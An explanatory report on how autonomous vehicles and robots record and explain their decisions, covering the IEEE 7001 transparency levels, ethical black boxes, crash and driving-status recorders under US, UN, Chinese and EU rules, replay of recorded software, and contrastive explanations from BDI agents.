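# How autonomous systems that act on sensor data explain their decisions to users and accident investigators

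## Systems that act on sensor data and the people who need their reasons

An autonomous embedded system is a machine whose built-in computer uses sensor data to choose physical actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots, care robots and robot vacuum cleaners. These machines sometimes do things that people living or working near them don't expect, and occasionally they injure someone. In both cases, people may ask why the machine acted as it did. Researchers who study explanation look for ways to answer quickly enough for people nearby and accurately enough for accident investigators.

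### From sensor to action

Suppose a car is driving itself along a city street at 50 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead. The car's cameras and radar measure light and echoes and output a stream of numbers in which nothing is labelled as a pedestrian. Perception software, which usually uses neural networks, turns these numbers into a statement such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". The decision layer uses that statement and the car's goals and rules to choose an action, in this case hard braking. Actuators, the motors and valves that move the machine, then apply the brakes. The sensors measure the slightly changed scene, and the loop repeats many times a second.

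An error can enter at any point in the loop from sensing to action. Low sun may blind a car's camera, the network may misclassify a pedestrian as a shadow, the decision layer may select the wrong action despite correct input, or the brakes may fail. All of these look the same to a bystander, who sees only that the car did not stop, so a useful explanation has to identify which failure occurred.

An embedded computer is one that sits inside the machine, which imposes limits that a program in a data centre mostly avoids. The strictest limit is time. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to stop. In the example, that leaves 8 metres for everything between light entering the camera and the brakes taking hold, and the car covers that distance in less than 0.6 seconds. Software that prepares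 explanations must not delay this process.

Memory and bandwidth are also limited. A single camera recording uncompressed colour video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes every second, or some 670 gigabytes an hour. A machine with several cameras cannot keep all of this or send it over a mobile connection, so its designers decide in advance what to save. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a British scheme for monitoring automated vehicles in service, relies mainly on data collected around unsafe events, and adds other ways of detecting events because this method misses some. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes sending all of a robot's information through one central component, so that it is available when someone asks for an explanation.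 To avoid bottlenecks, the architecture lets other components communicate directly, provided that the central one receives the same information at the same time.

Many embedded systems also have no screen for showing explanations. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard for transparency, describes a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner that shows what it is doing only through warning lights and sounds.

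### Rules and networks

How easily anyone can reconstruct a decision depends a good deal on the kind of software that made it. Symbolic software consists of explicit statements, rules and plans that a person can read. The car's decision layer might contain the rule "if a pedestrian is in my lane and less than 30 metres away, brake". A programmer defined every term in the rule. To find out why the car braked, an engineer checks whether the two conditions held. The engineer can also use the rule to work out what would have led to a different action, such as the pedestrian being on the pavement or 40 metres away.

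A neural network contains no such line to look up. Its input is the image as a list of numbers, about 6.2 million of them for the camera described above. A typical unit in the network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Many layers of these units produce a final score for "pedestrian". A training procedure, not a programmer, set the weights by adjusting them over many labelled images, each time in the direction that reduced the error. The arithmetic is simple, and anyone who has the weights and the image can repeat it exactly. But an individual weight does not stand for a leg or a coat, and the score comes from millions of small contributions acting together. A person can therefore inspect the whole network without understanding why it produced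 that score. The group that drafted the IEEE standard ran into this puzzle. Winfield and colleagues ask whether a thing is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand the behaviour that emerges.

Some methods help interpret a network after it has produced its output. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026), a paper on learned controllers for buildings, describes such methods as approximations and favors simpler decision software where the task allows it.

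Luckcuck and colleagues give the main decisions to a BDI agent, a symbolic decision-maker programmed with beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it is now pursuing). They confine neural networks to narrower jobs such as classifying images. A "belief" here is a statement about the world that the decision layer holds as true, whether or not it is true. In their worked example, a rover patrols a store of radioactive waste. On its way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, it forms the belief that an obstacle lies ahead and goes to Waypoint C instead. When an operator asks why, the rover can answer that its sensors indicate an obstacle on the route and that it must not collide with obstacles.

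That answer depends on the accuracy of the obstacle report behind it. If the perception system mistook a shadow for a barrel, the rover would still give the true reason for its detour but would not explain the mistake. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the supposed obstacle so that the operator can check it. Their example is a design, and they left its implementation to future work.

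Even readable software needs explaining. Many early expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosis, explained their conclusions by putting the rules into words. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), this proved inadequate. Someone given a list of rules still has to work out which ones mattered and why anyone wrote them.

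### Log, explanation and justification

People who ask for a system's "reasons" may want a log, an explanation or a justification. A log is a time-stamped record of events. It might show that perception reported a pedestrian at 20 metres and that the decision layer ordered full braking a tenth of a second later. An explanation selects the factors that led to the decision and puts them in a form the listener can follow, such as "the car braked because a pedestrian stepped into its lane". A justification adds an argument that the decision was right, for example that the car had a duty to give way and no safe room to swerve. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a study of reason-giving in law, distinguishes explanation from justification in this way and treats explanation as a part of justification. The difference matters most after a failure. If a car hits a pedestrian because its network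 classified the person as a shadow, the error explains the car's decision without justifying it.

Some machines store a reason alongside each decision. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that stopped when it detected a worker at 1.5 metres and logged a written rationale. Most logs contain less detail, so a person or a program must turn them into an explanation. Members of the IEEE working group disagreed about whether a machine should explain its own logs, because its interpretation of events may introduce bias or error.

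The basic requirement in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) is that an explanation correspond to the system's actual reasoning. The paper argues that an invented explanation can mislead and so be worse than none. This report calls an explanation that meets the requirement "faithful".

We can have high confidence that an explanation gives the system's real reasons if it is drawn directly from the decision software, or from a log of what the software did and which factors it considered. Explanations from a separate model that imitates the system need testing. Winikoff and colleagues suggest running the system on hypothetical scenarios. If the supposed reason changes and the behaviour does not, the explanation was wrong. Justifications also risk drifting into persuasion, according to the 2019 review.

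A good safety record does not explain individual crashes. If a fleet injures one person in every ten million kilometres, an insurer can use that figure, but it does not show whether the camera, the network, the rule or the brakes failed in a particular crash, or whether the fault will recur every time the sun is low. The paper on building controllers makes the same point about learned software in general, which may do well in testing but give no insight into its reasoning, so that nobody can diagnose a failure. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger accept in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* that a court may want a fleet's overall failure rate as well as the cause of the particular accident.

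### Who asks, and what the IEEE standard offers them

In a 2017 blog post, the roboticist Alan Winfield argued that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, a proposition he called radical. He added that different people need this information in different forms, and he named five groups. Winfield later chaired the working group that wrote IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE SA published it as the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), which keeps the same five groups.

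Users want a simple way to understand what the machine is doing and why, so that they can predict what it will do next. Someone who depends on a care robot may want to ask what it would do if she fell. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* notes that when people don't understand the machine, they hesitate or step in at the wrong moment, which can compromise safety.

Bystanders and the wider public did not choose the machine and may know nothing about it. They need to recognise it as a machine and to know what data it collects about them. They may also need somebody to establish the facts for them. *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, poses the "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a young girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. The problem is to decide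 what the vehicle should have recorded.

Before any accident, safety certifiers want evidence that the developers built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose. At the higher levels, they may need source code, test materials and the origin of the training data. Incident investigators need the sequence of events and, ideally, the internal decision process that preceded the harm, which requires a data recorder like the one in an aircraft. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why. Lawyers and expert witnesses have to interpret the investigators' findings. They also examine how the company worked, including its quality management and its assessment of ethical risks, because a claim may depend on a defect or on somebody's carelessness.

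The groups overlap more than the list suggests. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people took the viewpoints of several roles at different times. A passenger who wants reassurance, for example, may later become a claimant.

The standard sets levels for each group from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The table lists the levels for users and investigators, based on Winfield and colleagues' summary of the 2021 draft as it applies to robots. The draft did not define level 5 for users, so that entry follows Winikoff and colleagues' later summary of the standard.

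| Level | Users | Incident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident and allows playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" in text or speech | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
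| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The log also contains the reasons for the high-level decisions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Designers also supply tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. A designer may offer users the interactive guide without the manual, because the users' levels in the draft do not build on one another. The largest step for investigators is from level 3 to level 4. A recorder can pick up sensor readings and commands from the outside, but the reasons for a decision are inside the control software, and robots do not normally expose them. Winfield and colleagues also judged in 2021 that the "why" and "what if" functions for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics.

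Not every machine needs the highest level. For the hospital vacuum cleaner, the paper calls for levels 1 and 2 for users and level 3 for investigators, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The standard leaves such choices to a risk assessment. It also sets a very low bar for compliance, since a system need only reach level 1 for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that simply stating that a system complies would mislead. A buyer should ask which level the system meets for each group.

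The levels have another gap. An assessor checks whether a required feature is demonstrably present, so a "why" function that produces fluent but wrong answers might pass a careless check, even though the standard's definition of transparency requires honesty. Winikoff and colleagues wrote their scoresheet partly to add detail on this point. It covers how reliable the explanations are, what makes them reliable, and whether the system can answer contrastive questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?".

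### Before, during and after the event

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) classifies explanations by comparing the time of the explanation, t_E, with the time of the event it explains, t_X. The explanation comes before the event when t_E < t_X, during it when t_E = t_X, and after it when t_E > t_X. This order determines how much the explanation can contain and what the listener can still do about the event.

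Buiten and colleagues point out that a car should explain the situation before it hands control to its driver, because the driver has to act on that information. How much this matters depends on the degree of automation. The explanation affects safety when a person may have to take over. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) suggests that in a car that handles every situation by itself, the explanation may serve mainly trust and comfort.

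To explain an action in advance, a machine must predict what it will do. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes one way to do this for ships that steer themselves under human supervision. The software simulates the ship and the surrounding vessels five seconds ahead, runs its collision-avoidance planner on the predicted scene, and repeats the process. When the planner first departs from the autopilot's course, the software explains the manoeuvre before the ship begins it, which gives the supervisor time to think about it. The explanation depends on the forecast, so if another vessel turns unexpectedly, the manoeuvre may never happen. The simulation therefore stops at a time limit beyond which its predictions become less reliable.

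Designers shorten explanations for emergencies because there is little time to deliver them. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds, and by then the car in the earlier example has either stopped or hit the pedestrian. In the driving videos from the experiments in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), the car explained what it was doing and why as it acted, such as braking to avoid a merging vehicle, both on the dashboard and aloud. Luckcuck and colleagues also expect a terser answer under time pressure, since an operator who is busy reading may miss the chance to prevent harm.

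Afterwards, there is less time pressure, and an engineer can spend weeks studying half a second of driving. The person asking can also put follow-up questions, which help most with "why not?" because a conversation can narrow down the many possible answers. Earlier explanations may come up again at this stage, since a court may want to know what explanation the user received before the crash. But an investigator can work only with the evidence that survives, and a sensor reading or belief that the machine discarded may be impossible to recover.

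## Recording what the system sensed, believed and did

Flight data recorders came into use on larger aircraft in 1958 and have become a standard source of evidence for air accident investigators. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry an equivalent device that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident and to establish who was accountable. They also doubted that the public would trust robots without one.

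### The ethical black box

The earliest flight recorders stored data such as the positions of an aircraft's control surfaces and the pilots' movements of the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings such as the selected heading and altitude, as Winfield, van Maris and colleagues recount in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). A pilot chooses the heading, so storing it records the autopilot's goal. A robot with its own decision layer forms beliefs and selects among actions, so its recorder must also store those beliefs and choices.

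The 2022 paper, from the British research project RoboTIPS, is a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Its recorder is a software module that receives sensor data, commands to the motors, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does.

The recorder stores everything as labelled text. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, and another gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are operational records. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot has eight infrared sensors, six reading 0.05 and the other two reading 0.23 and 0.15. The same record contains the positions of both wheels, the battery level, and decision code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected".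 A comment explains that the decision was a left turn to avoid an obstacle on the right. An investigator could compare the stated reason with the two higher readings.

By default, the recorder logs motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, a camera image every 10 seconds, and user commands, such as "halt", whenever they occur. These rates suit slow machines. A robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second travels almost 3 metres between sensor records, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres. If a pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead of that car, the whole emergency could happen between two records.

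The draft's main weakness is that it requires so little. Every operational record must contain its size, the date and time, the robot's own clock reading and a checksum, but all the sensor, motor and decision fields are optional. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a recorder that stored no reasons. Winfield and colleagues want the recorder to help a robot answer "why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that a robot that reads its own recorder breaks the one-way rule. A designer could avoid this by sending the same data to a second store.

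Two research robots, the humanoid NAO and the wheeled e-puck, appear in the sample records. The authors planned an open-source library of model recorders. In the paper, they specify the format but do not test it in an accident investigation.

### Crash recorders, driving-status records and full traces

Vehicle recorders differ more in what they store than in how they store it. A crash recorder stores the vehicle's motion. A driving-status record shows whether a person or the software was in control. A full trace stores, in time order, what the system sensed, believed, chose and did.

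| Record | Typical contents | What an investigator can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash recorder | Speed, braking and throttle in the seconds before a crash | Whether and when the car braked | Who or what was driving, and why |
| Driving-status record | Times at which the software took over, handed back control or began an emergency manoeuvre | Who or what was driving, and whether the software asked the driver to take over | What the software had detected |
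| Full trace | Perception outputs, beliefs, available actions, choices and commands | Whether the fault first appeared in perception, the decision layer or the brakes | Whether perception was right, unless sensor data also survive |

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian and its crash recorder shows a steady 50 kilometres an hour until the impact. A distracted driver, a network that missed the pedestrian and a badly written rule would all leave this record. A driving-status record would show whether the driver or the system was in control. A full trace might show that perception reported a shadow in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, and that the decision layer correctly ignored shadows. The investigator would then need the camera images to judge whether the pedestrian could have been recognised at that moment.

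One device may combine several kinds of record. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Its record of handovers helps to determine who was responsible at the time of an incident. Its record of emergency procedures lets an assessor check whether the driving system responded correctly, and entries for braking, lights and signals show how the driving system dealt with other road users.

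A full trace also requires software with separate stages. Some newer cars use an end-to-end system, in which a single neural network handles everything from perception to decision. Such a network may never produce a statement like "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead", so there may be no belief to log. In that case, the trace consists of sensor data, commands and any internal values the engineers chose to save.

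### The rules in force

In the United States, crash recorders come under 49 CFR Part 563, a rule that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2006. It originally required 5 seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second. A study for the agency had found that 5 seconds often missed critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections and crashes where the vehicle left the road. The higher rate also leaves smaller gaps in the record, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres between readings instead of almost 7.

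Most manufacturers do not have to meet the new requirement yet. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced the original September 2027 deadline with a gradual schedule. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have later deadlines.

The dispute over this delay is about how much extra hardware and software work a longer recording needs. The car holds the latest readings in temporary memory, which loses its contents when the power fails, and copies them to permanent memory after a crash. Suppliers told NHTSA that a longer recording takes longer to copy, so the recorder may need larger capacitors to keep running if the crash cuts the electricity. Safety campaigners replied that the change needs only minor software work and a little extra memory. If each reading contains 20 values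 of 4 bytes, 200 readings take only 16 kilobytes, so the campaigners are probably right about the memory, but the suppliers may still be right about the power.

The rule also applies only to vehicles that have a recorder. An industry group warned that the original deadline might lead some manufacturers to disable their recorders, although campaigners said that over 99 percent of vehicles had them.

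Rules for automated driving also require a record of the driving system's status. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed for extended periods without further commands from the driver. It entered into force in January 2021, and an amended version followed in January 2023. The regulation requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which keeps a timestamped log of when the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a severe failure. It does not require a log of the objects the driving system detected. A recital in the EU's rules on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, states the intention to make Regulation 157 compulsory in the EU.

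A broader UN regulation on automated driving, number 185, is not yet in force, although headlines announced its adoption. The UN's forum on vehicle rules voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's member countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

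Under the new regulation, vehicles must carry a DSSAD and manufacturers must monitor how their systems perform on the road, UN News (2026) reported. The DSSAD logs handovers and emergency responses as they happen, according to a summary of the storage guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes documents on vehicle rules. It also keeps a partial trace of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a triggering event such as a collision. The responsible working group had agreed to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026).

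China's requirement, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44497-2024* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2026 for new models submitted for approval. It allows two types of recorder. Type I records particular events, including collisions and any request by the automated system for braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. Type II records continuously while the automated system is active. Passenger cars and light vans may have either type, but buses and heavier lorries must have Type II. A separate standard will extend recording requirements to driver-assistance systems from January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

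The EU's AI Act is more general. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks, monitor the product after its sale and supervise its operation, but the article does not explicitly require them to include the system's reasons. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reported that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

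Article 12 does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval law, which sets car makers' recording duties. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under that law for AI safety components.

### What a car can afford to store

A rough calculation shows why these rules ask for so little sensor data. Assume that a car has eight cameras of 2 megapixels, each taking 30 frames a second, and that a pixel takes 1.5 bytes. Video formats reach that figure by storing colour at a lower resolution than brightness. The cameras then produce

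8 × 2,000,000 × 1.5 × 30 = 720,000,000 bytes a second,

or about 2.6 terabytes an hour, before the designers add radar or laser scanners. Now assume that the car also writes a 2-kilobyte decision record ten times a second, with the detected objects, the chosen action and the reason for it. That takes

2,000 × 10 × 3,600 = 72,000,000 bytes an hour,

or 72 megabytes. The video takes 36,000 times as much space. A 1-terabyte store would hold 23 minutes of video or almost 14,000 hours of decision records.

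CLEPA, which represents Europe's automotive suppliers, objects that the proposed UN rules could needlessly increase cloud storage bills by making storage of non-essential data compulsory (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026). Its members have a financial interest in lighter rules. On the figures above, the objection is strong against storing continuous raw video but very weak against storing a continuous record of decisions.

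Compressing the video a hundredfold would reduce an hour of it to 26 gigabytes. But compression on that scale discards detail, and a network may classify the compressed image differently from the original. The usual alternative is to save sensor data only around a trigger. With the assumed cameras, 14 seconds of raw video take about 10 gigabytes.

Triggered recording works best when the system detects the danger. Under the Chinese standard, a car that detects a pedestrian and brakes at 8 metres per second squared creates a record. A car that fails to detect the pedestrian doesn't request braking, so a Type I recorder depends on the collision to trigger it. The standard tests the braking trigger by having another vehicle cut in front of the test car, a danger that a working system will detect.

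The collision may not trigger a recorder either. Part 563 sets the threshold at a change in speed of 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds, unless an airbag or similar device deploys first. Assume that a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian and that the two briefly move together. By conservation of momentum, the car slows by

50 × 75 / (1,500 + 75) ≈ 2.4 kilometres an hour.

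A pedestrian is too light to slow a car much. The car's change in speed can be less than a third of the threshold for recording a crash, so a fatal collision could leave no crash record. Designers can add other triggers, such as pressure sensors in the bumper.

A 20-second recording also misses causes that arose earlier. A camera may have shifted in its mounting an hour before the crash, or the decision layer may have accepted a wrong map ten minutes before. The recording would not capture either event, though the wrong position or map may still show up in later data. A low-rate log of calibration values and changes in belief would preserve this history and take up little storage.

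Recording only crashes also leaves investigators without data from uneventful drives. If a network missed a pedestrian before a crash, it helps to know whether the network had missed others who were not in the car's path. A company can collect this data by saving short random samples of ordinary driving.

### What replay needs

Replay means running the same software again on recorded or simulated inputs to see what it does. Investigators use replay to test possible causes, but it works only if the recorder saved more than pictures.

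The software has to be the same, including the program, its settings, the calibration of the sensors and the weights of every neural network. A manufacturer that updates its cars every few weeks must archive each version, and the car must record which one it was running. A short digital fingerprint of each file is enough for that. Regulation 157 requires the software version to be identifiable for every logged event. The RoboTIPS draft has an optional field for the robot's version but no dedicated field for its control software or network weights.

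The replay must also start from the same internal state. Perception software often follows an object over many frames to estimate its speed. If the replay starts half a second before the crash, the software has no earlier frames to draw on and may treat a pedestrian who has been walking for 3 seconds as someone who has just appeared. Engineers can save a snapshot of the software's memory, or start the recording early enough for the tracking to settle.

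Timing causes subtler errors. Cameras, radar and the main computer may each have their own clock. If two clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour will appear about 70 centimetres from its true position when an engineer combines the data. The recorder should save both the time when a sensor took each measurement and the time when the decision layer received it, because the software can act only on what has arrived. The RoboTIPS format records the time from both the robot's clock and the recorder's in case they disagree. In its sample log, evidently by mistake, a "run" command has a time stamp 11 seconds earlier than the record before it. In a real case, an investigator would have to decide whether to trust the order of the records or their time stamps.

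A program may behave differently on two runs with identical inputs. Several parts of it run at once, and a small delay can change which message arrives first. The program may use random numbers, or receive advice from remote assistance staff, who help driverless vehicles in difficult situations. The arithmetic can also vary, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can affect the result. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. If the computer subtracts before it adds the 1, the answer is 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and do not always use the same order. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter if a pedestrian score is very close to a threshold.

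Engineers can force the software to process messages in a fixed order, which may slow it down, or record the order of messages, the random numbers and every outside instruction. They can then check the replay against the original decision log. If the replay produces the same detections and commands at the same times, it is probably a good reconstruction. Otherwise, some relevant condition is missing, and the engineers may have to run the replay many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

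End-to-end systems make this check harder because they produce fewer intermediate results to compare. In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper on these systems to the UN working group on automated driving. The paper raises concerns about reproducing their behaviour and finding root causes after accidents, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues and then consider specific requirements.

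### How records fail

The RoboTIPS recorder overwrites its oldest records when its store is full. If the store has room for 400 records and the robot writes one every 2 seconds, it fills in about 13 minutes. A robot that keeps working after it injures someone will therefore erase its records of the accident, probably before an investigator arrives. The Chinese standard defines a "locked" status that stops new data from overwriting old data, but the RoboTIPS draft has no equivalent, so the operator would have to stop the robot or copy its records promptly.

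People may also alter or delete records. In comments to NHTSA, a group from the IEEE warned that someone could use a car's diagnostic port to erase crash data or obtain private information. It proposed locking the data with encrypted digital keys while still giving access to the owner and anyone with legal permission.

The checksum in the RoboTIPS format offers much weaker protection. A checksum is a short number calculated from a record's contents, so an accidental change usually produces a mismatch. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, so someone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. It also calls for a 64-bit value but provides a field of eight hexadecimal characters, which holds only 32 bits. A digital signature made with a secret key would reveal an edit by anyone who lacked the key. Each record can also include a fingerprint of the one before it, which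 would reveal deletions. If the manufacturer holds the key, an investigator still has to trust the manufacturer or obtain an independent copy of the records.

Records from different devices can be hard to match. *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), which would amend UN Regulation 160 on crash recorders, excludes the vehicle's identity, its location, information about its user, and the date and time of the event from crash data. This protects privacy, but investigators then need another way to connect the crash data with the driving-status record. Regulation 157 provides one by requiring the DSSAD to log when the crash recorder triggers.

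Finally, investigators have to be able to access and read the data. Access to Tesla's crash data has already been disputed in court. The Chinese standard prescribes an export file format. For the new UN regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists provisions requiring data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. Investigators who can open the file may still not understand it. For example, the RoboTIPS draft lets the manufacturer or operator define decision codes, so code 0020 may mean "turn left" on one robot and "stop" on another. Investigators therefore also need the list of codes for that robot and, for any stored network values, the software that produced them.

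## How a symbolic decision-maker explains an action

A full trace of a few minutes' driving may contain thousands of entries, but a user who asks "why did you do that?" wants a sentence or two, so a program has to find the few entries that led to the action. This is easiest with symbolic decision software. Much of the research concerns BDI agents, whose beliefs, goals and plans resemble the reasons people give for their own actions.

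### The reasoning cycle of a BDI agent

The BDI model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who proposed it as an account of how people decide what to do. Programmers have built a wide range of BDI languages since the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987, according to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020). In most of them, the programmer gives the agent a library of plans. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, write a plan as

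π = (τ, γ, β)

The trigger τ is an event, such as a new goal or a new belief. The context condition γ must follow from the agent's current beliefs. The body β is a list of steps, each of which is either an action or a smaller goal that needs its own plan. When an event matches the trigger and the agent's beliefs satisfy the condition, the agent can adopt the plan as an intention.

An agent usually has several intentions in progress and works on them in turn. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, describe the cycle of Gwendolen, a BDI language for programs that engineers want to verify. Slightly simplified, it has five stages:

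1. Select an intention from the queue.
2. Find the plans whose trigger and condition fit it.
3. Choose one of them, by default the one that comes first in the program.
4. Carry out the next step, which may be an action, a change of belief or a new goal.
5. Read the latest reports from perception, add new beliefs and remove those that perception no longer supports.

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) gives the main parts of a Gwendolen program for a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear store. The goal of inspecting a waypoint triggers a plan to drive there, unless the rover is already heading for the entrance or believes the radiation is dangerous. When the rover arrives, another plan takes a radiation reading, records the waypoint as inspected and adds the goal of inspecting the next one. Separate sensor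 software labels readings below 120 green, readings from 120 up to 250 orange, and anything higher red.

Suppose the rover measures a radiation level of 130 at waypoint 4. It forms the belief "danger: orange", which triggers a plan to drive to the entrance, on the condition that the rover is not already on its way out. An operator who expected the rover at waypoint 5 can find the reason in the plan's trigger and condition.

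### Goal-plan trees

Unlike a plan library, a goal-plan tree shows at a glance which plans serve which goals and what else the agent could have done. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses a version in which each leaf is an action with a precondition, which must hold before the action, and a postcondition, which holds after it. Every other node is a goal with at least one child, and the goal's type determines what the agent does with the children.

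| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| all | Carries out every child, in any order |
| seq | Carries out every child in a fixed order |
| one | Chooses one child from those whose conditions hold |
| sone | Goes through the children in a fixed order and takes the first whose condition holds |
| xone | Takes the only child whose condition holds, because the conditions exclude one another |

The first two types are AND nodes, since the agent needs all the children. The other three are OR nodes, where the agent makes a choice. The three OR nodes lead to the same behaviour in many situations, but they need different explanations. For example, if the conditions exclude one another, saying that one of them held implies that the others did not.

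Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches coffee. Its tree has an OR node at the top with three options. Coffee from the staff kitchen is free but poor, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, is free and decent, but Ann has to be in. Coffee from the shop is good but costs money.

### Answering "why did you do X?"

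The answer is a set of factors, each a desire, a belief or a preference (which Winikoff calls a "valuing"). To find them, the procedure starts at action X in the tree and looks at the nodes above it, along with the trace of what the agent did.

For desires, it collects the goals above X but leaves out the OR nodes, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee" and gives more information.

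The procedure takes beliefs from the preconditions of X and of the actions before it in the trace, leaving out any precondition that an earlier step was bound to bring about. For example, an agent must be at the shop to buy coffee, but the explanation does not need to mention this if the agent has just walked there. The procedure then adds the conditions on X itself and on the goals above it, because the agent could not have reached X without them.

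The remaining beliefs concern options the agent could not take. At "one" nodes, the procedure lists the failed condition of every rejected option, such as "Ann was not in her office". At "sone" nodes, it lists only the failed conditions of options that came earlier in the order, because the agent never reached the later ones. At "xone" nodes, it lists none.

If the agent could have taken another child of a "one" node but did not, the procedure infers that the agent preferred the child it took.

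In the worked case, the agent fetches its own staff card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and the agent has money. The answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred using its own card to using a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

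Every item is correct, but most people would stop listening before the end. Someone who asks about the card probably doesn't need to hear about Ann.

### Using the foil as a filter

People often have an alternative in mind when they ask why a system did something. Winikoff uses this alternative, the foil F, to filter the reasons. Someone who asks "why did you do X instead of F?" is still asking for the reasons for X, but only those that bear on the choice between X and F.

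The filter removes any goal above both X and F, along with the condition on that goal, because it would have applied either way. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Someone who asks about X presumably found the earlier actions unremarkable, or they would have asked about one of those instead.

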